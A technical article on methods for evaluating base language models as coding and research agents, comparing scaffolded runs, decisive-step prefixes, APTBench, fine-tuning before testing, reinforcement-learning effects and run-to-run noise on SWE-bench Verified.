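Yu and colleagues also ran base models from beginning to end, but reached the opposite conclusion about whether it is worth doing. They gave six base models only the task description, with no steps from another agent. Five of them fixed no bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, fixed 20.2%, although three of the others become better agents after post-training. The team concludes that such runs can't rank base models and that the one positive score is misleading because it reflects the model's familiarity with agent records more than its coding ability.

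The two teams' measurements are compatible. The one model both teams tested scored 20.2% outside ASAP, close to the 24% it reached in ASAP without a prefix. Qin, Huang and colleagues haven't tested the five models that scored zero. Running one of them in ASAP, with its format, hints and prefix, would show whether the zeros come from the models or from the set-up. The objection about familiarity still applies to ASAP, though. GLM-4.5 may have scored lower than Qwen3.5-9B because it knew less about software or because it had seen fewer agent records, and the success rate doesn't show which.

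A score of zero can also have a trivial cause. Yu and colleagues describe a model that scored zero while the server was overloaded and about 35% when they ran it again. The missing replies had looked like ordinary failed attempts.

### Starting just before the decisive edit

Their own solution is to let the base model take over much later. They replay the edits from a strong agent's successful run in order and run the project's tests to find the first edit after which the tests pass, which they call the decisive step. The base model gets everything before that step, with the project in the matching state, and has three steps to finish the repair. Any edit that passes the tests counts, even if it differs from the recorded one.

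Step 11 is decisive in the date-parser repair. The base model would already have the line about Python 3.6, the failed invoice test and the contents of the invoice module, and would only have to make the parser return a plain date.

The results for the six models look very different from the results of their full attempts. The middle column gives the percentage of 98 repairs that each model finished at least once in eight attempts, and the other two columns give ordinary success rates on SWE-bench Verified.

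| Base model | From the task description | From the decisive step | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.0 | 68.4 | 80.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.0 | 63.3 | 79.0 |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0.0 | 58.2 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20.2 | 52.0 | 69.2 |
| Nemotron Super | 0.0 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| Nemotron Nano | 0.0 | 18.4 | 38.8 |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro can evidently write correct repairs, but in this set-up it couldn't get through an attempt from the start. The models are in the same order in the last two columns, and the rank correlation over all ten base models in the study is 0.99. With 32 attempts instead of eight, the correlation falls to 0.91, because the best models then finish over 80% of the repairs and their scores bunch together. With prefixes from DeepSWE, a harder benchmark, the correlation was 0.95 at 32 attempts.

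This is excellent agreement for a forecast, but the base model takes over when nearly all the long-horizon work is done. The strong agent has already found the relevant files, discovered the hidden requirements and recovered from its own mistakes, so the test mostly measures whether the base model can then make a correct edit. ASAP leaves far more of the work to the base model, and its scores therefore depend more on whether the model can keep an attempt going at all.

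Most developers haven't adopted either approach. Singhal and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Yu and colleagues', call agent benchmarks "unreliable before post-training". *No Second Run* describes a model whose developers had agents attempt 220,000 coding tasks in nine scaffolds and kept 1.1 million of the resulting records as pre-training data. They still tested the base model on thirteen benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and tested it on agent tasks only after post-training.

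### ASAP and APTBench on the same models

APTBench and ASAP have only two base models in common, Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5. On software tasks, APTBench puts Qwen3-30B-A3B narrowly ahead, while ASAP puts GLM-4.5 ahead. The rankings differ only because GLM-4.5 has a suspicious score of zero on APTBench's repair commands. Without that column, both put GLM-4.5 ahead on software, and their rankings also match on research tasks. ASAP separates the models much more clearly on software. GLM-4.5 fixes at least twice as many bugs as Qwen3-30B-A3B in either scaffold, but its APTBench score without the repair column is less than 3 points higher.

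Yu and colleagues have since used an automated reviewer to check 1,682 of APTBench's multiple-choice questions on software, running code where necessary. It found that 43.2% of them didn't have exactly one correct answer. Among questions on installation errors, the share was 90.5%. One question on repair plans had two identical options, only one of which counted as correct. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but this example is hard to dispute.

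Even so, APTBench's software average ranked their ten base models in much the same order as post-training did, with a correlation of 0.88. The correlation for the deep-research average was 0.90. These results support APTBench more strongly than the original comparison on six models. The correlations were only 0.38 and 0.32 for the columns on bug location and on tests, where most models had scored no better than guessing. Flawed questions can evidently still rank models, provided better models tend to choose the expected answer more often.

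Nobody has tested ASAP's forecasts on a comparable set of models, and doing so would take much more computation than running APTBench. Eight attempts at each of 500 bugs require 4,000 sandboxed runs and up to 120,000 model calls for each model and scaffold, while APTBench requires one short answer to each of 5,982 questions. The sandboxed runs do give the evaluator a full record of what the model did in every attempt.

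## Fine-tuning briefly before the test

ASAP adapts the scaffold to the base model. An evaluator can instead fine-tune every candidate briefly on the same examples, so that each one can work in an ordinary scaffold, and then run an ordinary agent benchmark. NVIDIA's mid-training team chose its data this way after measures that needed less compute proved too unreliable.

The idea comes from work on short benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that one model family can look better than another only because it has trained on more material like the test. They proposed fine-tuning all models on the same task-relevant data before comparing them. After this adjustment, most of the sudden jumps in ability reported for larger models disappeared.

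Agent tests have the same weakness, as GLM-4.5's low score in ASAP suggested, and a shared set of examples would at least reduce it.

### What to hold fixed

Peng, Zhang and colleagues used this method to compare mid-training mixtures for Qwen3-14B. They fine-tuned every version on the same mix of agent records, software tasks and chats for two passes, with the same peak learning rate and 128,000-token limit. They computed the loss only on the agent's reasoning, replies and tool calls. They also gave the version without mid-training the same technical adjustment for long texts as the others, because that adjustment alone could otherwise have explained a difference.

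The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and a rate that suits one model may damage another. Trying the same number of rates on each candidate is therefore fairer than using one rate for all of them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, trained each model separately at three rates and kept the copy that did best on questions set aside for this choice.

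The token budget is ambiguous when models tokenize text differently. The same 70,000 records might come to 1.4 billion tokens for one model and 1.2 billion for another. If both trained on the same number of tokens, the first would see fewer tasks, so it seems better to train both on the same records. A model with a short context limit may also lose the ends of the longest records, where the agent runs its final tests and submits.

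Every candidate needs the same scaffold, step limit, sampling settings and number of attempts. The fine-tuning records should come from projects outside the benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues say this method measures a model's potential rather than its present performance. If the fine-tuning examples show agents reading the configuration file before they edit anything, the fine-tuned model may find the line about Python 3.6 in the date-parser repair, even though the base model would have gone straight to the edit. The score estimates how good a starting point the base model is for this kind of training.

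### Agreement among 61 models

The largest test of the method covers short tasks. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models from six families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on each of 24 benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. They used up to 50,000 of each benchmark's own training questions, and checked whether the models ranked in the same order across benchmarks.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau over all pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. This means that two benchmarks disagreed on roughly one pair of models in four without fine-tuning and one in eight with it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

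After fine-tuning, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rose with the computing power used for pre-training. So even when rankings agree, the method may be very good at identifying the bigger, longer-trained model but little help in choosing between two data mixtures for models of the same size. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning gave odd results, for example because more than a fifth of the models didn't improve. None of the remaining 24 is an agent benchmark.

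They found that ranking base models by bits per byte on new text, before any fine-tuning, agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average tau 0.78). The agreement was weaker for instruction-tuned models (0.51). An evaluator who wants a rough order of very different base models may therefore not need to fine-tune them.

There is also a theoretical argument for the method. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers who can train for the test. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, fine-tuning before the test produces exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality.

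### Four base models after 70,000 examples

Qin, Huang and colleagues tried the method on agent tasks, as a check on ASAP. They fine-tuned four of their six base models on the same 70,000 examples and ran each of them three times on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with SWE-agent as the scaffold. All figures are percentages:

| Base model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Gain | Pass@3 before | Pass@3 after |
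|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23 | 37.47 | 3.24 | 46.5–48.6 | 53.20 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85 | 24.60 | 2.75 | 34.7–36.9 | 37.60 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38 | 19.60 | 12.22 | 15.3–16.9 | 31.80 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12 | 18.70 | 11.58 | 14.7–16.3 | 31.60 |

The order stayed the same, but the two weak models gained about four times as many points as the two strong ones, probably because the Qwen3.5 models could already work as agents and learned little from the examples, while the other two learned the format and routine of the job.

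Pass@3 before fine-tuning is given as a range because the published comparison reports Pass@8 for the base models and Pass@3 for the fine-tuned ones. A model normally fixes more bugs in eight attempts than in three, so Qwen3.5-9B's drop from 46.60% to 37.60% doesn't show that fine-tuning reduced the number of bugs it could fix.

Qin, Huang and colleagues also report Pass@2 and Pass@4 for the base models, which limit the possible values of their Pass@3. Each further attempt adds less than the one before, so Pass@3 must be at least halfway from Pass@2 to Pass@4, and below Pass@4 by at least the average gain from attempts five to eight. This puts Pass@3 for the base Qwen3.5-9B between 34.7% and 36.9%, so it rose slightly after fine-tuning. Pass@3 also rose for the other three models.

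The gains may also understate the effect of fine-tuning because the base models had a reference prefix and the fine-tuned models apparently did not. The prefix added 9 points to Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on a sample of 100 bugs, so fine-tuning may have improved this model by more than the measured 3 points.

Four models can be ranked in only 24 orders, so two unrelated rankings would have a rank correlation of 1.0 about 4% of the time. Even that figure overstates the evidence here, because Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 4 were nearly tied both times, 0.26 points apart before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, and their order could easily have been reversed. If we count them as tied, only three positions remain, and the probability of a chance match is one in six. Most people would also have guessed that the newer Qwen models would beat the older one and that the larger of the two newer ones would come first.

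Qin, Huang and colleagues didn't include MiMo-V2.5, which would have made a harder test because it led Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by only a few points in ASAP. They present the result as a consistency check and don't conclude that ASAP predicts post-trained performance. The same caution applies to the result from Peng, Zhang and colleagues, who also report a perfect rank correlation, over four cases, between gains on a retrieval test before fine-tuning and gains on a Chinese web-search benchmark after it.

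### Three fine-tuning sets on two base models

If a ranking depends on the fine-tuning data, the method measures the match between model and data as much as the model. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, provide a useful check. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on about 300 billion more tokens of agent and reasoning data to get a new base model for web research, AgentFounder-30B-Base. Then they fine-tuned both the ordinary and the agent-trained base on three different sets:

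- Set A has general conversations first, then agent records with explicit reasoning.
- Set B mixes the two kinds in both stages.
- Set C uses general conversations and agent records with summarised reasoning.

The scores are percentages of tasks solved. BrowseComp questions have answers that are hard to find on the web, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert-level questions.

| Set | Base model | BrowseComp, English | BrowseComp, Chinese | GAIA | HLE | Average |
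|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary | 26.9 | 29.8 | 67.0 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| A | Agent-trained | 31.4 | 35.6 | 72.8 | 30.4 | 42.6 |
| B | Ordinary | 28.6 | 35.6 | 71.8 | 27.0 | 40.8 |
| B | Agent-trained | 39.9 | 43.3 | 72.8 | 31.5 | 46.9 |
| C | Ordinary | 24.5 | 36.7 | 68.9 | 27.9 | 39.5 |
| C | Agent-trained | 38.8 | 44.3 | 71.8 | 28.9 | 46.0 |

The agent-trained base won all twelve comparisons. Its average lead was similar with all three sets (5.75 points with A, 6.13 with B and 6.45 with C), so any one of them would have been enough to show which base model is better.

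Results on the individual benchmarks are much less stable. On English BrowseComp the lead was 4.5 points with set A and 14.3 with set C, while on HLE it shrank from 6.9 to 1.0. Some of this is noise. GAIA, for example, had only 103 questions here, so a lead of 1.0 is a single question. On English BrowseComp, set C was the worst choice for the ordinary base and nearly the best for the agent-trained one. A developer who tuned the recipe on one base model could therefore end up with the wrong recipe for the other.

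Comparing base models fine-tuned with different recipes can even reverse their ranking. On Chinese BrowseComp, the ordinary base fine-tuned on set C scored 36.7, higher than the agent-trained base fine-tuned on set A. Comparisons of published scores for finished agents routinely mix recipes in this way.

A lead of about 6 points is also larger than many that training teams care about. The extra training data included discarded records from Su and colleagues' earlier post-training, so one base had already been trained on something close to the fine-tuning task. If two bases differed less, the choice of set might well determine which one scores higher.

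The choice of fine-tuning data can change a model's score. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on a standard set of mathematics problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset. They propose reinforcement learning on the test questions instead, without the answers. The model first practises on one solved example to learn the format. It then answers each question many times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. The choice of solved example changed the result by less than 1%.

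This would be hard to apply to software repair. Two correct patches rarely look the same, so there is no obvious majority to reward, and practising on the benchmark's own projects could teach the model where their bugs are. Agent evaluators will probably do better to use two or three different fine-tuning sets and trust a ranking only if it holds for all of them.

### Cost, and a model that is no longer the same

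Qin, Huang and colleagues raise two objections to fine-tuning each checkpoint: it costs more, and it changes the model under evaluation.

If 70,000 fine-tuning records average 20,000 tokens, one pass takes 1.4 billion tokens. Fine-tuning nine checkpoints at three learning rates each then takes about 38 billion, nearly as many as the 40 billion that Peng, Zhang and colleagues used to mid-train a single version of their model. This is little compared with the trillions of tokens in a full pre-training run, but the sandboxed attempts take additional compute. Fine-tuning before the test is therefore more practical for a final choice between a few mixtures than for routine checks.

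The second objection is harder to answer. When a fine-tuned model runs every test before it submits, it may have learned the habit from pre-training or from the 70,000 fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning can also hide differences between models. The gap between the best and worst of the four models shrank from 27 points to 19. A team comparing how well two checkpoints recover from failed tests might find that the examples had taught both to recover.

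Varying the amount of fine-tuning data would help to separate the ability a checkpoint already had from what fine-tuning taught it. If one checkpoint does well after 1,000 records and another needs 70,000, the first probably had more of the ability beforehand. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a method for forecasting when a model that still performs at chance level would start to succeed with further training.

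They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, and four short benchmarks. With few-shot prompts, the checkpoints with 3 billion parameters were near chance on all of them. After fine-tuning, scores took off at weaker checkpoints, and more fine-tuning data moved the take-off earlier still. They describe this with

score = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

where L is the checkpoint's pre-training loss and D the number of fine-tuning examples. B is the score at chance level, and the score starts to rise once the loss falls below E(D). They fitted A, B, k, α and C to the fine-tuned results, and then set D to the handful of examples in a few-shot prompt. This gives the loss at which a future model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

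On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 nats of the loss at which larger models began to succeed. It worked for models with up to 4.3 times as much training compute on MMLU and 3.9 times on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times on the other two. Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for a hard programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model (70 billion parameters) solved 0.16% of the problems. They expected success to begin at about 325 billion parameters, but had no model of that size to test the forecast on.

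They warn that the method may work less well for agents, because agents have to combine many skills and fine-tuning on limited data often fails to improve a model broadly. In the date-parser repair, for example, a few hundred examples can teach a model to run the tests, but perhaps not to connect a failed invoice test with an edit it made three steps earlier.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

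Safety evaluators want an upper limit on what an agent built from a base model could do. Most agents are trained with reinforcement learning, so whether testing the base model can set that limit depends on what reinforcement learning does to the model.

Suppose a base model fixes a certain bug in 1% of its attempts, and a trained version fixes it in 60%. The trained version looks far more capable if each model gets one attempt, but with 64 attempts the base model has a 47% chance of fixing the bug at least once. In some sense, the base model already had the ability, and training made it more reliable.

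Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this is most of what current methods achieve in mathematics and programming. Given enough attempts, base models catch up with their trained versions. The range of problems a model can solve often narrows as training continues, and the base model could already produce the trained model's lines of reasoning. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. If this held for agents too, a base model's Pass@k with a large k would roughly bound how well it could perform after reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues except distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, because it can add new ways of reasoning.

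Wang and Heckel found a similar result in mathematics. In published results, fine-tuned versions of one base model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. When all of the models were first trained on the test questions, that lead nearly vanished, except for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which kept their lead.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* disputes the conclusion even for reasoning tasks, while other replies hold that agents are different. Zhai and colleagues trained a search agent by reinforcement learning and, for comparison, fine-tuned another on expert solutions to the same 200 problems. Each agent then had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. This is how many questions out of 100 each one solved at least once:

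| Type of question | Starting model | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no searches | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

After reinforcement learning, the agent could solve five dependent-search questions that it couldn't before, and could no longer solve one. This is weak evidence of improvement, because a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the agent gained three questions and lost three. The evidence that it outperformed the fine-tuned agent is stronger, because it could solve nine questions that the fine-tuned agent couldn't, and the reverse was true of only one. Imitating experts may have made the fine-tuned agent less flexible, so a test that fine-tunes first could underestimate what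 reinforcement learning would achieve.

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares agents before and after training in four environments, including programming and database queries. The trained agents did better no matter how many attempts both were given, but only when each attempt allowed enough turns. With few turns the lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed, so a strict step limit can hide the gains from training.

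Given the same situation in a programming task, the trained model chose a better action than the starting model only 46.8% of the time. This rose to 67.3% after a deliberately inserted error, and the trained model finished 38.5% of the tasks with such errors, compared with 22.9% for the starting model. The training mainly improved recovery from errors, which matters much more in a long attempt than on a short question.

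Zhu and colleagues also found that the starting model gave the trained model's individual actions almost as much probability as its own. Over a whole successful run, the small differences added up, making the run vastly more probable under the trained model. Part of the gap may reflect a change in wording, because their measure includes the text of the reasoning. But small differences in per-step success rates also compound over long tasks. If steps are independent, a model with a 90% success rate per step completes a 100-step task about once in 38,000 attempts, while a model with a 99% rate completes it in 37% of attempts.

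For such a task, the dispute is partly about terminology. Yue and colleagues' description may still apply, because the base model could have produced the successful run, but no evaluator will run 38,000 attempts to see that happen. A run of 64 straight failures is compatible with a true success rate of up to 4.6%, which training could raise.

How much training can improve performance seems to depend on the base model as well as the method. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) built small artificial worlds with crafting recipes so that they could control everything a model learned in pre-training. Later training was unnecessary, effective or unable to help, depending on the length of the task and the quality of the pre-training data. When the data was poor and the tasks were long, a common form of reinforcement learning stopped working sooner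 than distillation from an ideal teacher that corrects the model's own attempts.

Zhu and colleagues, like Zhai and colleagues, apparently started from post-trained models. Both studies' results still make it risky to assume that an agent trained from a base model will fail where the base model does. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal base-model losses but very different abilities, which shows how much later training can add. A good score after brief fine-tuning proves that someone can build an agent at least that capable from the base model, so it is a lower limit. A longer or better recipe might still succeed where a brief one scores poorly.

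## Comparing checkpoints: noise, leaked answers and where runs break down

Training teams often choose between checkpoints whose agent scores differ by a point or two. A difference that small may disappear when the team repeats the attempts, or it may exist only because one checkpoint has seen more of the answers. If the difference is real, the team still has to read the attempts to find out what the weaker checkpoint gets wrong.

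### Solved once, or solved every time

Pass@1, the share of attempts that succeed, is the same for a model that always fixes a quarter of the bugs and for one that fixes every bug a quarter of the time. Repeated attempts separate the two. If a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

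where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With 8 attempts, 2 successes and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 15/70, or 0.79. (Putting the observed success rate of 2/8 into 1 − (1 − p)⁴ gives 0.68, and this shortcut comes out too low on average.) A benchmark's Pass@k is the average over its tasks.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) recommends also reporting the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). In their tests of ASAP, Qin, Huang and colleagues counted the bugs that each base model fixed in all eight attempts. The table below shows their results with SWE-agent on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified. The last column is calculated from the first two.

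| Base model | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Bugs fixed all eight times | Average successes (of 8) per bug fixed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 37.70% | 59.40% | 82 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 34.23% | 56.20% | 67 | 4.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.85% | 46.60% | 16 | 3.8 |
| GLM-4.5 | 15.97% | 41.40% | 4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.38% | 24.20% | 0 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 7.12% | 23.00% | 0 | 2.5 |

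If Qwen3-30B-A3B had a 7.38% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt, its Pass@8 would be about 46% instead of 24.20%, so its successes must be concentrated on certain bugs. Even on those, it fails more often than it succeeds. A developer planning reinforcement learning may care most about Pass@8, because the training needs some successes to reinforce. Anyone relying on the model as it is would care that there was no bug it fixed on every attempt.

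The number of bugs a model fixes on every attempt is a harsh measure, because a model with a 90% chance of fixing a bug will fix it eight times in a row only 43% of the time. The number also falls as attempts are added, so it is only comparable between models given the same number of attempts.

Base models aren't obviously less consistent than finished agents with the same success rate. DeepSWE-preview, an agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, had a Pass@1 of 34.4% and fixed 15.5% of the bugs in all five attempts. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B had a Pass@1 of 34.23% and fixed 13.4% in all eight attempts, and its share for five attempts would be at least as high. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and their scaffolds differ.

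### Nine checkpoints from one training run

Qin, Huang and colleagues also ran ASAP on nine checkpoints of their internal 30-billion-parameter model. Its pre-training had five stages. They tested a checkpoint from the end of each stage and, for the first four stages, another from after two-thirds of the stage's tokens.

| Stage | Context length | Data | Pass@1 at two-thirds | Pass@1 at the end | Gain | Gain on conventional benchmarks |
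|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,000 | General text | | | 2.23 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8,000 | Better text, questions and answers, instructions | 9.42% | 10.15% | 0.73 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 32,000 | Trajectories added | 22.95% | 27.30% | 4.35 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 128,000 | Trajectories continued | 28.85% | 29.95% | 1.10 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 256,000 | Trajectories continued | | 30.65% | | |

Stage 3 introduced both trajectories and the 32,000-token context, so it is unclear which caused the large rise. An attempt of up to 30 steps easily exceeds 8,000 tokens. The team used YaRN to extend the stage 2 model's context beyond its training length, but a model may use the extended context poorly. To separate the two causes, the team would need a second version of stage 3 with the longer context and ordinary long documents instead of trajectories.

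Comparisons within a stage avoid this problem because the data and context length stay the same. In stages 1, 3 and 4, the conventional average barely moved while the agent score kept rising. Qin, Huang and colleagues conclude that ASAP is substantially more sensitive to progress in agent abilities.

### Testing the gains against chance

The team gives no margins of error for these gains. The estimate below isn't theirs, but it uses their published scores.

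If a model fixes a bug with probability p, the outcome of a single attempt has a variance of p(1 − p). Pass@1 is the average of p over all bugs, and Pass@2 is the average of 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². Therefore

Pass@2 − Pass@1 = average of p(1 − p)

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B can stand in for the stage 4 checkpoints, since its score is similar. Its Pass@2 is 42.82%, which is 8.59 points above its Pass@1. (Qwen3.5-9B, which scores somewhat lower than the stage 4 checkpoints, gives nearly the same figure, 8.76.) With 500 bugs and 8 attempts at each, the standard error, or typical random error, of one score is

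√(0.0859 / (500 × 8)) ≈ 0.0046

or 0.46 points. For the difference between two such scores it is √2 times as large, about 0.66 points.

The gain of 1.10 points in stage 4 is 1.7 standard errors. Two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much about one time in eleven, so the gain isn't clearly real. For stage 2, the weaker models are better stand-ins. They give a standard error of 0.50 to 0.65, so the gain of 0.73 is well within the range of chance. The gains in stages 1 and 3 are more than three standard errors, even with the largest variance among the six models in the table. The further 0.70 points between the ends of stages 4 and 5 could easily be noise.

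Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run noise independently by running three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, on the same 500 bugs. The standard deviation of a single run's score was between 0.7 and 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The formula above gives 1.3 points for one run of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which is within that range. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

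They also calculate how many runs a comparison needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. At the median noise level, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. By the same method, detecting the stage 4 gain would take about 23 runs of each checkpoint.

A few repeated runs can also agree by luck. *SWE-agent* (2024), the paper that introduced that scaffold, reports six runs on 300 bugs, with scores between 17.33% and 18.67%, and concludes that the average varies relatively little. But Pass@2, the share of bugs solved in at least one of two runs, was 5.95 points above Pass@1, the average share solved in a single run. That gap implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points per run, almost three times the 0.49 reported.

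Runs still differ at temperature zero, where the model always takes its most probable token, because small numerical differences in the software that runs the model change some tokens. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and later put its edit in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Temperature zero can also lower the score. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%.

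### Noise from the choice of bugs and checkpoints

Repeating the attempts shows how much a score varies on these 500 bugs, which Wang (2025) calls prediction noise in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. The score would also vary with a different set of 500 bugs, which Wang calls data noise. Wang recommends comparing two models bug by bug, because similar models tend to fail on the same bugs. In an example with two training runs started from the same checkpoint, data noise was only about a sixth of the prediction noise of a single run. If that ratio holds for Qin, Huang and colleagues' checkpoints, including data noise raises the standard error of a difference from 0.66 to about 0.72 points.

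Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next, for reasons that repeated attempts at a single checkpoint can't reveal. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, observed a range of 1.7 points on a set of school science questions over the last 30 checkpoints of small models. They define two quantities:

- Signal is the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the average score.
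- Noise is the standard deviation of the scores of one run's last few checkpoints, divided by their average.

Researchers used models trained on 25 datasets to test whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio matters when choosing a training dataset. Teams often train small models on each candidate dataset and assume that larger models would rank the datasets in the same order. Benchmarks with a higher ratio predicted the larger models' ranking more reliably (R² = 0.63), while signal alone and noise alone had little relation to how reliable the prediction was.

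By this standard, Qin, Huang and colleagues' comparison with conventional benchmarks is incomplete. They compare gains in points, but an average over many large benchmarks may be much less noisy than the agent score. If its standard error were 0.05, for example, the stage 1 gain of 0.25 on conventional benchmarks would be five standard errors, a clearer improvement than the agent score showed. To settle this, the team would have to test several neighbouring checkpoints with both methods.

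Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces both kinds of fluctuation. In Wang's SWE-bench Verified example, the difference between the two training runs was 1.7 standard errors at a single checkpoint and 3.5 after averaging over five consecutive ones. A team that can run eight attempts per bug may therefore do better to run two on each of four neighbouring checkpoints than all eight on one.

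Another remedy is to replace the usual score with a smoother measure, as Heineman and colleagues did with the bits per byte of the correct answer. On MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and the share of dataset pairs that small models ranked correctly from 68% to 95%. None of their 30 benchmarks is an agent task. On agent tasks, routine text can also outweigh the decisive tokens in the bits-per-byte measure.

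### Where attempts break down

A score doesn't show what changed between two checkpoints, but the trajectories do. Qin, Huang and colleagues compared 4,000 attempts per checkpoint, matched by bug and opening steps. An evaluator can ask the same questions about every attempt, roughly in the order in which things go wrong:

1. Can the scaffold read the model's turns, and are its tool calls valid?
2. Does it open the relevant files?
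3. Does it edit the source code?
4. Does it run tests?
5. If a test fails, does it edit again?
6. Does it submit its work?

Stage 2 mostly improved the internal model's tool calls, raising the share that were valid from 79.78% to 97.06%. But at the end of that stage, only 36.33% of attempts produced a patch (a set of changes to the code) that could be applied to the project. By the end of stage 3, 63.88% did. The model also edited source files on its own in 42.86% of attempts, ran tests in 65.64%, and got stuck repeating commands much less often.

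The 17-point gain in stage 3 came from the model both getting as far as an edit more often and choosing better edits. The share of usable patches that fixed the bug rose from 28% at the end of stage 2 to 43% at the end of stage 3. If that share had stayed at 28%, the increase in usable patches would have raised the score to only about 18%. The remaining 9 points or so came from better patches.

More attempts produced a patch than edited the source code, which is possible because a patch counts even if it contains only a new test script.

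### Two ways to fail

Qin, Huang and colleagues looked more closely at their two strongest base models, using three attempts at each of 100 bugs.

| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MiMo-V2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | 99 of 300 | 126 of 300 |
| No patch at all | 73 | 101 |
| Patch that failed | 128 | 73 |
| Share of patches that were correct | 43.6% | 63.3% |
| Stopped for repeating itself | 9 | 24 |
| Failed patches that changed no product code | 19 | 5 |
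| Failed patches that broke something else | 44 | 20 |
| Median size of a failed patch | 16 lines | 11 lines |

Qwen acts readily but imprecisely. It tends to edit the wrong layer of the code, implement only part of the requested fix, or change more than it needs to. MiMo edits more precisely, but it often explores until the attempt ends. In the date-parser repair, an agent like Qwen might change the parser at step 6 and submit without detecting that it had broken the invoice module. An agent like MiMo might repeatedly read the parser, the configuration file and the tests until it ran out of steps.

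The contrast is real but somewhat weaker than this sample suggests. On all 500 bugs, about 44% of Qwen's patches and 58% of MiMo's were correct, a gap of 14 points compared with 20 in the sample. MiMo may also look precise partly because it never produces a patch for many of the hardest bugs. Qwen broke other code more than twice as often, but it also had many more failed patches. Among failed patches, 34% of Qwen's and 27% of MiMo's broke other code, a difference that could be due to chance.

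The team suggests different training data for each model. Qwen would train on pairs of patches in which the smaller, correct patch is preferable to a broad or misplaced one. MiMo would train on trajectories that move from a limited search to a specific hypothesis and an edit. Nobody has yet tested whether such data fixes the models' weaknesses.

The same measurements on the post-trained versions show which of these habits differ most from the base models':

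| Share of attempts | Qwen base | Qwen post-trained | MiMo base | MiMo post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixed | 34.23% | 49.40% | 37.70% | 74.00% |
| Valid edit to source code | 69.99% | 79.41% | 62.12% | 96.34% |
| Ran tests | 85.90% | 96.80% | 76.80% | 99.77% |
| Edited again after a failed test | 31.80% | 63.78% | 28.28% | 57.27% |
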